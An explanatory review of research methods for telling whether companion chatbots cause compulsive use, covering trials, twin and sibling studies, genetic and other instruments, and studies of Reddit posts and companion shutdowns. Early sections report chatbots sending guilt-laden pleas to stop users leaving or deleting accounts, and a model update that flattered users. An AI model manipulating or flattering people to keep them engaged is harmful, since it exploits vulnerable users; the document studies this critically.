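This is good evidence that a design can keep people talking after they have said they want to leave, which at least resembles a loss of control. But these participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so staying another minute did not go against a decision of their own. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt might matter more after a year, as it did for Replika users who felt that their companions needed them.

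The experiment also did not measure whether anyone came back the next day. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A tactic could therefore prolong a conversation but drive the user away later. The users who stay despite such messages may be those who find it hardest to leave, but the experiment did not test this.

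Users have described similar appeals when they try to quit altogether. Shen and colleagues identified 11 reports of emotional manipulation in the Reddit posts they collected. One user complained about a message that appealed to "the love that we shared" when they tried to delete their account. An appeal at that point matters more than one at the end of an evening, because many people try to regain control by deleting the app.

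### What companies test

Companies can randomise designs on a scale that no university can match. Chai's 2023 tests used groups of about 10,000 new users and found that a reward model made conversations up to 70% longer. The tests are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbot was tiny by today's standards, but it is still unusual for a company to publish such tests.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes a more recent test by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in randomised tests seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests why such a test did not reveal the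 problem, since most people prefer the flattering chatbot when they compare a few short conversations.

A company that did look for harm could still get the wrong answer if it counted only the people who kept using the app. Suppose it gives a plain version to 1,000 new users and a tuned version to another 1,000. Each group includes 200 vulnerable people. As in the earlier example, 30% of the vulnerable people and 5% of the others use some technology compulsively, whichever chatbot they have. After a month, 40 vulnerable people and 160 others still use the plain version, while 100 vulnerable people and 200 others still use the tuned version.

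| | Plain version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| People still using the chatbot | 200 | 300 |
| Compulsive users of some technology among them | 20 (10%) | 40 (13%) |
| Compulsive users of some technology among all 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The tuned version seems to make people more compulsive if only those who stayed are compared. It makes no difference across everyone assigned to it, and this is the only randomised comparison. But if those who stayed are now compulsive about the chatbot, the tuned version has twice as many compulsive users as the plain one. In that case, it has drawn them away from whatever they would otherwise have used compulsively, such as a game or a betting app.

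### More use is not the same as compulsive use

Chai's result is also an average, so it doesn't show whether use rose for everyone or only for a few people. Suppose everyone chats for 20 minutes a day and a new design raises the average by 70%, to 34 minutes. Everyone might be chatting for 14 minutes more because the conversations have improved, or 95% of people might carry on as before while the other 5% go from 20 minutes a day to five hours. Only the second case would worry a doctor. A company could quickly tell the two apart by looking at how the extra minutes are distributed, and could then ask the heaviest users whether they had tried to cut down.

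The randomised trials of chatbot design have mostly measured something other than loss of control.

| Trial | What chance decided | Could people choose how much to chat? | Effect on compulsive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Yes, above five minutes a day | None detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | Dose of relationship-seeking | No, the schedule was fixed | Not reported |
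| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging replies | Only within set sessions | Not reported |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Reply to a goodbye | Yes, for up to 10 minutes | Not reported |
| Irvine and colleagues at Chai | Reward model or none | Yes | Not reported |

Only Fang and colleagues measured compulsive use, and the versions of ChatGPT they tested weren't tuned to hold attention. Chai tuned its chatbot to hold attention but reported only how long people talked to it and whether they came back.

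Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best evidence so far that how a chatbot behaves can make people want more of it without making them any better off. But the trial could not have shown anyone losing control of their use, because the researchers scheduled each conversation, paid participants to attend, and gave them no way to talk to the chatbot at other times.

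## Twin and sibling comparisons

Researchers can't assign vulnerable people to years of heavy chatbot use, so those who study long-term use have to compare people who chose different amounts of it. Comparing identical twins is fairer because they have the same genes, are the same age and grew up in the same home. If only one twin uses a chatbot, the other twin's behavior is the closest available estimate of how the user would have behaved without it.

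In the earlier example of a thousand people, 18.9% of chatbot users and 8.0% of non-users used some technology compulsively. Suppose each user had an identical twin who was equally vulnerable but didn't use the chatbot. If selection explained the whole gap, 18.9% of those twins would be compulsive too. If the chatbot explained all of it, 8.0% would be, and in the mixed world, 10% would be. We could therefore survey these twins to find out which of the three worlds we were in.

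Nobody appears to have published a twin study of chatbot use by December 2026. The evidence comes from cannabis and from older technologies.

### Separating genes from upbringing

Identical twins share all their genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers use this to split the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genes, C is the part due to the home the twins shared, and E is the part due to experiences that only one twin had, plus measurement error. Then:

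correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. A is called heritability.

*Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding underlying the association between media use* (Ayorech, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) studied about 4,000 pairs of British twins with an average age of 22. For general media use, which covered social media, video games and phones, the correlation was 0.49 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 2 × (0.49 − 0.23) = 0.52. C, the share of variation due to shared environment, would then be 0.49 − 0.52 = −0.03, but a share cannot be negative. The study's full model estimates C at zero and heritability at 49%, and attributes the other 51%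 to individual experience and measurement error.

The method assumes that sharing a home adds as much to the similarity of fraternal twins as it does to that of identical twins. It also assumes that twins don't copy each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) used American earnings records for 44,500 twin pairs to estimate the heritability of working for a firm that pays well. The estimate fell from 21% to 7% when they left out pairs who worked for the same firm. If identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to recommend a companion app to each other, chatbot use will look more heritable than it is.

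### What heritability does not mean

A heritability of 49% means that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in screen time within one group of people at one time, not half of any one person's screen time. The figure can be quite different in another group. Nilsson, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2023), in *The genetics of gaming*, asked the parents of 32,006 Swedish twins how often their children played computer and console games. Among boys, heritability was 31% at age 9 and 63% at age 15. Among girls, it stayed between 20% and 24%, while the shared home accounted for 60% to 71% of the differences. Parents may have given similar answers for both twins, which would exaggerate the influence of the home.

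High heritability also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of compulsive use. For example, a partly inherited tendency to feel guilty might make some people unable to leave a chatbot that sends messages pleading with them to stay. Compulsive use would then be heritable, but a company could prevent it by removing those messages.

Heritability does support the selection explanation. Ayorech, von Stumm and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Media*, argue from a study of British 16-year-olds that people choose media partly to suit their inherited tendencies. If so, heavy and light users already differed before they started using the product.

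### Comparing twins who differ

Heritability describes a whole population. To look for an effect of chatbot use, researchers would need a co-twin comparison, which compares twins who use different amounts. Let Y be an outcome such as loneliness, X the amount of use, F everything the twins share, and U everything else that affects only one of them:

Y1 = βX1 + F + U1

Y2 = βX2 + F + U2

Subtracting one line from the other gives:

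Y1 − Y2 = β(X1 − X2) + (U1 − U2)

Comparing twins removes F, even if no one measured it. If twins who chat for two hours a day more than their co-twins are on average 0.4 points lonelier, β is 0.2 points per hour of daily use, provided that the differences in U are unrelated to the differences in use.

Comparing fraternal twins removes only half of the genetic differences, so their results are a useful contrast to those of identical twins. If use affects the outcome, the link between them should be about as strong within both kinds of pair as among unrelated people. If genes explain the link, it should be weaker within fraternal pairs and disappear within identical ones. If upbringing explains it, it should disappear within both.

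Ordinary siblings are easier to find than twins. *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of research on mental disorders, describes eight studies of siblings whose mother had smoked during one pregnancy but not another. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was more common than usual even in the children whose mother had not smoked while pregnant with them, which suggests that something else about these families explains much of the link between smoking and ADHD. Smoking was still strongly associated with birth weight, so the comparison could detect an effect where researchers expected one.

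Sibling comparisons are poorly suited to studying chatbots because siblings are born at different times. A girl who turned 14 in 2021 and her brother who turned 14 in 2026 would have encountered very different chatbots at that age.

### Cannabis in twins

The best-known co-twin study of the gateway hypothesis is *Escalation of Drug Use in Early-Onset Cannabis Users vs Co-twin Controls* (Lynskey, Heath and colleagues, 2003). It covers 311 same-sex pairs of Australian twins in which one twin had used cannabis before age 17 and the other had not. The twins' median age was 30 when they were interviewed.

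In a study like this, only pairs in which the twins also have different outcomes affect the odds ratio. Suppose that in 50 pairs one twin went on to use cocaine and the other didn't, and that in 40 of those pairs the cocaine user was the twin who had used cannabis early. The odds ratio is then 40 to 10, or 4.

The early users' odds of other drug use, alcohol dependence and drug problems were 2.1 to 5.2 times those of their twins. These ratios barely changed when the researchers adjusted for other risks that could differ within a pair, including early drinking or smoking, childhood sexual abuse, conduct disorder and depression. The association was not significantly weaker in identical twins than in fraternal twins. Lynskey and colleagues concluded that shared genes and upbringing cannot fully explain the association. They suggested the same social explanation as Lynskey and Agrawal's later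 review.

That is stronger evidence for a gateway effect than the order of use or the dose-response pattern, because a disposition that both twins share cannot explain a difference between them. But something that happened to only one twin still could. A 15-year-old who makes older friends may get both cannabis and cocaine from them, while his twin stays at home. The twins were also recalling their teenage years more than a decade later.

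Later twin models supported a shared disposition to use cannabis and other drugs, but did not rule out that cannabis use contributes to other drug use. In 2007, Agrawal, Lynskey and colleagues fitted 13 models to data from 4,152 Australian twins (*Contrasting models of genetic co-morbidity for cannabis and other illicit drugs*). In some models, the same risks led to both cannabis use and other drug use. In others, cannabis use itself, or a high risk of it, raised the risk of using other drugs.

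For trying drugs at least once, the best model for men had overlapping risks for cannabis and other drugs. It scored −5.6 on a measure of fit where lower is better. A model in which the risk of using cannabis influences the risk of using other drugs scored −5.2, which is too close to choose between them. Under one of the two best models for women, 26% of high-risk cannabis users had a raised risk of trying other drugs that their general disposition did not explain. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a common predisposition accounts for part of the association and that causal effects remain possible. Their study drew on the same Australian interviews as the 2003 study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

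Cleveland and Wiebe (2008), in *Understanding the association between adolescent marijuana use and later serious drug use*, found a different result in American twins. Within fraternal pairs, the twin who had used more cannabis as a teenager later used more hard drugs, but within identical pairs, differences in cannabis use did not predict later differences in hard drug use. Genetic confounding would produce this pattern, and Cleveland and Wiebe interpret it as a partly inherited path of development rather than a gateway.

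But they also adjusted for how much cannabis each twin's friends used. If cannabis leads to other drugs through the people users meet, as Lynskey and colleagues suppose, that adjustment could remove part of the effect. The adjustment can't easily explain why the link remained in fraternal twins, whose results were adjusted in the same way. Measurement error, which distorts estimates more in identical pairs, might explain some of the difference between the two types of twins.

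Finnish researchers avoided relying on distant memories by questioning more than 4,100 twins at age 12 and following them to 17. *FinnTwin12 Cohort*, a review of that project, reports that early smoking was the strongest predictor of using cannabis and other illegal drugs, even in comparisons of twins where only one had smoked early. The review still describes a causal effect as uncertain.

Together, the twin studies make it unlikely that chance alone or upbringing alone links early drug use to later drug use. Inherited disposition matters, but most of the studies find an association that it does not fully explain. It is still unclear whether the drug or events in one twin's life explain the rest.

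### Compulsive internet use, gaming and social media

Twin studies of technology use have mostly estimated heritability. The table combines figures from both British studies, the Swedish gaming study and *The Association Between Frequency of Social Media Use, Wellbeing, and Depressive Symptoms* (Sametoğlu, Pelt and Bartels, 2025), which covered 6,492 Dutch twins aged 16 to 89. The figure for compulsive internet use comes from an earlier Dutch study that Nilsson and colleagues cite.

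| What researchers measured | Twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic media use | British, average age 22 | 43% |
| Compulsive internet use | Dutch | 48% |
| Online gaming | British, age 16 | 39% |
| How often children play games | Swedish, ages 9 to 18 | 20% to 63% |
| Facebook use | British, age 16 | 24% |
| Time on social media | Dutch, ages 16 to 89 | 72% |
| How often people post on social media | Dutch, ages 16 to 89 | 54% |

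Of the measures with published details, problematic media use is the closest to compulsive use. Its six questions covered feelings of withdrawal, lost sleep and putting the phone ahead of important activities. The correlations were 0.46 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 58%, well above the published 43%. Identical twins were more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, which doesn't fit a model in which the effects of genes simply add up. Certain combinations of genes might matter, or identical twins might influence each other more than fraternal twins do.

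The published heritability of 54% for posting is also doubtful. The correlation was 0.53 for identical twins and 0.45 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a heritability of only 16%, with 37% due to the shared home. The 54% comes from a model that left out the effect of the shared home for all eight of the study's measures at once.

Ayorech and colleagues tested whether the people who use technology most are also those with an inherited risk of poor mental health. They checked whether one twin's media use predicted the other twin's mental health, and whether it was a better predictor in identical pairs. Genes accounted for 38% to 62% of the links between poor mental health and either problematic use or online bullying. They conclude that shared genetic vulnerabilities largely explain why the problems occur together.

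The figures would be much the same if problematic use made people depressed and nothing else connected the two. Genes that lead to problematic use would then also lead to depression, and the genetic share of the link would equal the heritability of problematic use, which is 43%, or about 61% after correcting for measurement error in the questionnaire. If shared genes were the only explanation, the genetic share should be close to 100%. The result therefore fits an effect of use at least as well as it fits purely genetic confounding. It would also fit depression leading to problematic use, and the researchers accept that either could influence the other.

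In the Dutch study, correlations between social media use and well-being or symptoms of anxiety and depression were tiny, ranging from −0.09 to 0.10, and 8 of the 15 were not statistically significant. Genes accounted for 80% to 99% of the four correlations that the researchers could break down. None of the correlations due to individual experience was significant, so there was no clear sign that the identical twin who used social media more was worse off. For most people, there was little harm for either explanation to account for, but these averages could still hide a severe effect on a small group.

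Evidence from gaming suggests that vulnerability may not be fixed. In the Swedish study, how often children played at 9 correlated only weakly with how often they played at 15 (0.26 for boys and 0.20 for girls). Most of the genetic and environmental influences at each age were new. A child who seems at low risk from today's chatbots may therefore not be at low risk from those she uses as a teenager.

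*Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) is the twin study closest to the question of chatbot use. It asked 162 pairs of twins in Beijing about their attitudes to robots and AI. Heritability was 49% for feeling at ease with robots and 27% to 32% for the negative attitudes it could model. These estimates are rough because the sample was small. For personal unease about robots, a model with only genes and one with only a shared home fitted the data almost equally well. Attitudes to robots also don't establish how much someone uses chatbots, since a person who finds robots frightening may still spend her evenings talking to a companion on her phone.

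### Why a co-twin comparison can still mislead

Whatever makes identical twins' habits differ may also affect the outcome, as in the earlier example of a breakup. If only one twin divorces, comparing the twins controls for their shared genes and childhood but not for the divorce.

Comparing identical twins can even increase the bias from events such as divorce, which don't usually happen to both twins at the same time. In the British data, about half of the variation in media use lies between twins in the same identical pair. If such events account for 10% of the variation in use among people in general, they account for about 20% of the variation within pairs. The bias they cause in the estimate of β then roughly doubles, even as the bias from shared causes disappears.

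Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for differences that neither twin fully chose. *Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects* compares twins living in American states where recreational cannabis is legal with their co-twins in states where it is not. People choose where to live, but few choose a state only for its cannabis law.

Measurement error is a more predictable weakness. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. If a measure of use has a reliability of 0.8, a study of unrelated people would find about 80% of a true effect. Within pairs, the share is:

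(reliability − twin correlation) / (1 − twin correlation)

If a measure has a reliability of 0.8 and twins' scores correlate at 0.49, the share of the variation in differences between twins that is real is (0.8 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 61%. Comparing twins removes the real variation they share but none of the random error, so error makes up more of what is left. The table applies the formula to general media use, with an assumed reliability of 0.8, and to problematic media use, with the reliability of 0.70 that Ayorech and colleagues report.

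| People compared | Share of a true effect found: general use | Share of a true effect found: problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 80% | 70% |
| Fraternal twins | 74% | 64% |
| Identical twins | 61% | 44% |

If a questionnaire measures chatbot use poorly, an effect that is the same for everyone would look weaker when comparing fraternal twins and weaker still when comparing identical twins. Researchers expect the same pattern from genetic confounding, so they could easily conclude that genes explain a link when measurement error produced the pattern. Using app records would reduce this problem.

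Twins may also affect each other's outcomes. If a woman starts confiding in a chatbot instead of her twin, both may become lonelier, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

Only chatbot users can develop compulsive chatbot use, so a twin study of it would need pairs in which both twins use chatbots but in different amounts, or in which one uses a companion app and the other a plainer assistant. Such pairs may be scarce, which affects how large a new study would have to be.

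### Genes as instruments

Researchers who lack data on twins may still be able to use genes as an instrument, which is something that changes how much people use a product, is unrelated to their prior risk, and affects the outcome only through use. Genes are an appealing candidate because chance largely decides which of a parent's genes a child inherits, and later events such as a divorce cannot change them.

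Alcohol is a favourable case. A gene variant common in East Asia makes drinking unpleasant, so people who carry it drink less, for a reason that biologists understand. If they also have less of some disease, drinking is a plausible cause. For chatbots, researchers would have to rely on a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny influences of many variants. They would then calculate:

effect of use = difference in outcome between high and low scorers / difference in use between them

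Suppose people with high genetic scores chat for 10 minutes a day more than people with low scores and are 0.02 points lonelier. The estimated effect is 0.002 points per daily minute, or 0.12 points for each hour a day. If the same genes also add another 0.02 points of loneliness by making people shy, the total difference is 0.04 points and the estimate doubles to 0.24 points for each hour a day. When genes barely change use, even a small effect on loneliness through another route can greatly distort the estimate.

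The known genetic scores are poor instruments for media use because they predict it weakly and can affect outcomes through other routes. Ayorech and colleagues combined nine scores, for eight psychiatric conditions and for education, and explained about 0.6% of the differences in problematic use. Higher genetic risks of schizophrenia and autism were associated with more problematic use, as was a lower score for education. Each could affect loneliness in many ways unrelated to phone use. Brown (2026), in *Screen habits and mental health share genetic roots, study suggests*, reports similar overlap among 16,000 Norwegian teenagers, whose genetic risk of heavy screen use was related to the genetics of ADHD and depression. This overlap is expected under common liability, and it violates the requirement that an instrument be unrelated to prior risk.

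Weak genetic scores also remove little confounding. When Ayorech and colleagues adjusted for the scores they had, the links between media use and mental health shrank by less than 2%. When they assumed hypothetical scores that captured all the heritability found in twin studies, the links disappeared. The share of the links attributed to genetics depended almost entirely on how much heritability the scores were assumed to capture.

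A genetic score specifically for chatbot use would probably require DNA and usage data from hundreds of thousands of people, and chatbots would have changed by the time researchers had collected the data. Genes that drew people to typed role-play in 2024 may have little influence on who talks to a voice companion in 2027, just as new genetic influences on gaming appeared as the Swedish children grew up.

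Genes also act from birth, whereas most users have had companion chatbots for only a few years. The genetic variants linked to chatbot use may have led people to television, games or solitude long before that. Researchers could check for this in older data. If a genetic score for chatbot use already predicted loneliness in 2015, when hardly anyone had a companion chatbot, the variants must affect loneliness in some other way.

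## Instrumental variables and natural experiments

Genes make poor instruments for chatbot use, but a price rise, a ban or a lottery might work better. An instrument must change how much people use the chatbot, be unrelated to their prior risk, and affect the outcome only through use. Researchers can check the first condition in their data, but they mostly have to argue for the other two, because nobody can measure every risk or every other route to the outcome.

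The calculation given earlier for genetic scores works for any instrument and is called the Wald estimate. If Z is 1 for people whom the instrument pushes towards use and 0 for everyone else, X is the amount of use and Y is the outcome, the estimate is:

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0])

The top line is the instrument's effect on the outcome, and the bottom line is its effect on use.

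*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital trial in China, shows how the division works. The trial randomly gave some patients access to a medical chatbot before their appointments, and they used it before 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90%. Patients without access could not use the chatbot, so the estimated reduction from using it is 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27 points. This is larger than the effect of access because the calculation attributes the whole difference to the 17.1% of visits before which patients used the chatbot.

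As with genes, a second route to the outcome would distort the estimate. The hospital sent patients with access a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot. Suppose the message alone led some patients to think harder about their treatment, and that this lowered prescribing by one point. The chatbot would then account for only 3.6 points, and the effect of using it would be 21 points instead of 27.

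### Whose use the instrument changes

The 27-point estimate applies only to the patients who used the chatbot because the hospital offered it. They were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than the patients who ignored it. The trial provides no estimate for the other 83%, who might have reacted differently to the same advice. The method also assumes that the instrument doesn't have the opposite effect on some people, as a ban would if it made some teenagers more eager to use an app.

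This limit matters especially for research on compulsive use, because the people who have most trouble stopping may be the least likely to respond to an instrument. Suppose a companion app makes 900 casual users lonelier by 1 point each and 100 compulsive users lonelier by 10 points each. A price rise leads 270 casual users and 10 compulsive users to quit. If quitting removes the harm, the Wald estimate is (270 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 280, or about 1.3 points. That is the correct average for the people who quit, but it is far below the app's 10-point effect on compulsive users.

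### Cigarette prices and the gateway

In *Testing Gateway Theory*, Beenstock and Rahav (2002) tested whether smoking leads to cannabis use by comparing Israelis born in different years, who had faced different cigarette prices. Teenagers don't choose the price of cigarettes, so if those who grew up when cigarettes were cheap also used more cannabis, their own dispositions are a less likely explanation. Beenstock and Rahav concluded that smoking causes cannabis use, but found much weaker evidence that cannabis use causes hard drug use.

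The weaker result for the second step doesn't necessarily mean that its effect is weaker. Suppose a price cut raises smoking by 5 percentage points, and smoking raises a person's chance of using cannabis by 20 points. Cannabis use then rises by only 1 point. If cannabis raised the chance of using hard drugs by the same 20 points, hard drug use would rise by 0.2 points, which is far harder to detect. Birth years also differ in more than cigarette prices. For example, cannabis may have been easier to buy in some years than in others.

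American studies of the same idea disagree. *Do Higher Cigarette Prices Encourage Youth To Use Marijuana?*, a 1999 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a 10% rise in cigarette prices would reduce young people's probability of using cannabis by 3.4% to 7.3%, as one would expect if smoking led to cannabis use. But Anderson, Matsuzawa and Sabia, in *Cigarette Taxes and Teen Marijuana Use*, examined state cigarette taxes from 1991 to 2017 and found no support for a gateway effect or for the rival worry that teenagers replace expensive cigarettes with cannabis. A single instrument in one country and period is therefore weak evidence for a general claim about a drug, and probably for one about chatbots too.

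### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. Students did not choose when it reached their college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined its arrival dates at 775 American colleges with 17 rounds of a student health survey. They compared how mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed over the same period at colleges that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between colleges, such as tougher courses at the ones that got Facebook first.

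Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to a rise in depression of two percentage points from a base of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics predicted a high risk of mental illness. This is much better evidence that effects vary with prior risk than the surveys of companion users provide, because Facebook could not have changed the characteristics that the researchers used to define risk.

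Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college, not the effect of an individual student joining. A student who never joined could still have been affected if her friends organised their parties on Facebook, so dividing the college-wide effect by the number of users would give a wrong estimate of the effect of joining. Companion chatbots could likewise affect their users' friends.

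The study also found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use. The results fit better with students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. A product can therefore harm vulnerable people without making them use it compulsively. Researchers who found that a chatbot made people lonelier would still have to test whether it caused compulsive use.

### A lottery for game consoles

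Game consoles were so scarce in Japan during the pandemic that shops held lotteries to decide who could buy one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022* (2024) used these lotteries as a natural experiment and found that owning a console improved mental well-being by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure. The full survey had 97,602 responses, but the lotteries involved far fewer people. A chart in Osaka University's *Video gaming improves mental well-being, landmark study finds* (2024) gives 1,773 for the Nintendo Switch lottery.

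The lotteries picked winners at random, so winners and losers who entered equally often should be alike. It is less certain that winning affects well-being only through gaming, because people may be pleased to have won something scarce or annoyed to have lost, and a winner could sell the console at a profit. The lotteries also took place when people had few other ways to spend an evening, so the benefit of gaming might be smaller in ordinary times. The result is weak evidence about people who would not have sought a console, since everyone who entered wanted one.

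Of the two consoles studied, one benefited adolescents less than other people and the other benefited them more. Companion apps may differ just as much in their effects.

### Reddit users before and after Replika

No published study has used an instrument of this quality for companion chatbots. The nearest work, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified Replika users on Reddit by the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep" in their posts. The researchers collected everything these users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

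They built three comparison groups from people who posted about ChatGPT and similar assistants, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums about films and cute animals. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers gave each person a made-up one. They then grouped people by how closely their earlier posts resembled those of Replika users, in how often they posted, which words they used and how often they sounded lonely or depressed. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The estimate is:

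(change in Replika users) − (change in comparison group)

Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after the starting date, relative to all three groups. The difference in the share of posts showing signs of loneliness was about half a percentage point.

But lonely language barely changed among Replika users (+0.03 on the study's scale). The difference arose because it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. The study therefore shows harm only if Replika users would also have become less lonely without Replika, and the way the groups were matched is a reason to doubt that. Suppose 4% of Replika users' posts sound lonely in a typical year, compared with 2% of other people's. To match the groups, the researchers have to pick other people who reached 4%, many of them in an unusually bad year. The next year, the comparison group's figure falls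 to 3%, while the Replika users' figure stays at 4%. Replika would then appear to have added one percentage point of lonely posts, even though it had no effect.

The researchers report that the groups followed similar trends before the starting date, but this check would not reveal the problem, because they matched people on the whole earlier year. The finding on suicidal language is harder to dismiss, because such language rose among Replika users (+0.12) as well as falling in the other groups. For depression, one of the paper's two methods shows a significant increase compared with voice assistant users, and the other shows a small, non-significant decrease.

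People must also have had a reason to post in a Replika forum when they did. The study looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play the next month. If people first came to the forum to protest or grieve the change, the study would count their distress as following their use of Replika.

### What posts can and cannot measure

Unlike survey answers, posts are dated, don't rely on people remembering how they felt a year ago, and were written without knowing that researchers would read them. But they record what people express rather than what they feel. Someone who finds a forum where others talk openly about loneliness may start to write about her own for the first time, even if she is no lonelier than before.

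The loneliness classifier also makes mistakes. It was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people and was right about 90% of the time in tests. If 20 of every 1,000 ordinary posts express loneliness, and the classifier is right about 90% of both the lonely posts and the others, it would flag 18 lonely posts and 98 others. Only about one flag in six would be correct. Posts about companionship may also trigger more false flags than posts about films. If so, Replika users would look lonelier in the later year even if they felt the same, because by definition they had posted in Replika forums only after their starting date.

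Compulsive use is harder still to detect, because someone who cannot stop talking to Replika might be too busy chatting to post on Reddit.

### Thirty disruptions

Do, Yuan and colleagues studied what happens when a company changes or withdraws a companion (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026). They found 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026, including 11 shutdowns or removals of a particular character or model. For 19 events, they had enough data to analyse posts from the 90 days before the change and the 14 days after it.

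The study used an interrupted time series, which extends a forum's earlier trend and measures how far posts depart from it after a change. It compared the chatbot's forum with forums about films, mental health and Alexa, so that if bad news made posts more anxious everywhere, the increase would not be counted as an effect of the change to the chatbot.

On average, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain, and the data are consistent with no increase. Loneliness and depression did not reliably change on average. But when a change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% and loneliness by a further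 35%, compared with milder changes.

These results describe forums as a whole and may not reflect changes in individual users. Upset users may post more after a change to a chatbot while contented ones stay silent, which would make the forum sound more distressed even if no individual felt worse. Do and colleagues also included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly, except where users lost access to a companion entirely. Their averages therefore probably overstate the distress that a typical update causes.

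### Possible instruments

Companies and regulators change chatbots often enough to provide many candidates for an instrument. The table covers the most obvious ones.

| Change | Who it affects | Does it act only through use? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against Replika, February 2023 | Users in Italy | No. Users may lose a companion and learn that a regulator considers it risky |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | Users who had that kind of relationship | No. The companion seems to change character |
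| GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Users who preferred that model | No. A different model takes its place |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, late November 2025 | Users under 18 | Not for existing users, but nearly so for teenagers who had not started |
| Outages | Whoever wants to chat at that hour | Partly. An outage also causes frustration |
| Price rises and limits on free use | Mostly people who can't or won't pay | Nearly so for new users |
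| Staged feature releases | Whoever the company picks first | Rarely. The feature also changes the conversations |

Comparing Replika users in Italy with users in neighbouring countries would mix the effect of losing the app with the effect of losing one feature. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing the data of users in Italy, but Replika removed erotic role-play in the same month, so users in France or Spain also went through a disruption.

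The removal of erotic role-play has a different weakness. Do and colleagues cite research in which users mourned and their mental health got worse even though they could still talk to their companions. If people kept chatting about as much as before, the denominator of the Wald estimate would be close to zero, and the result would be huge and meaningless. The removal of GPT-4o could have the same problem, because ChatGPT users could carry on with its replacement, GPT-5.

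Character.AI announced its age limit of 18 in October 2025. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over it, who should differ little in prior risk. They would have to allow for teenagers who lie about their age or switch to another app, which would weaken the instrument. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as being allowed to gamble in many countries.

Outages come closest to random assignment, because their timing doesn't depend on how any one user is doing. But they last hours, while people lose friends over months or years, so outages are better suited to studying short-term outcomes, such as whether people went to bed earlier or messaged a friend that night. Because people who chat at 3 a.m. may differ from those who chat at noon, researchers could compare each person's behavior on the night of an outage with their behavior on other nights.

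Researchers could use price changes to study effects over longer periods. Do and colleagues mention that Chai blocked free use in certain countries, and that users found out only when they reached the limit. If Chai chose the countries for commercial reasons, the decision had little to do with any one user's loneliness. Loneliness could still be changing differently across countries, so researchers would need data from before the block. They would also learn mainly about people who stop when they have to pay, and the most compulsive users may not be among them.

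Staged releases are the best candidate instrument if the company picks the first users at random. But a new voice feature, for example, might make people chat for 20 minutes longer and also make the companion feel more human. If those users become lonelier, researchers cannot tell whether the extra minutes or the voice caused it, and the Wald estimate would wrongly attribute the effect to the minutes. Comparing users who got the feature early with those who did not would still show its overall effect, which is often what a regulator wants to know.

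### Why sudden loss misleads

When a company withdraws a companion chatbot overnight, all its users stop at once, so a study of the shutdown can include even people who would never volunteer for a two-week break. But a shutdown, like a short ban, can make a harmful product look helpful because people feel worse at first. Losing a companion for good can also cause grief, which is an effect of the loss and not of the earlier use.

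Suppose that years with a companion chatbot have made its users 5 points lonelier on a 100-point scale, and the company then shuts it down. Within two weeks, seeing more of other people has reduced their loneliness by 1 point, but grief has added 8, so they are 7 points lonelier than before the shutdown. A researcher who treated the shutdown as an instrument would conclude that the companion had been reducing loneliness by 7 points. The estimate has the wrong sign, and the companion would seem more beneficial the more attached its users were.

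The distress shows attachment, since people would not mourn a companion they barely cared about. But users can become attached to a companion that helps them or to one that isolates them, and their grief looks much the same in both cases, just as someone can badly miss a partner after leaving a relationship that was bad for them.

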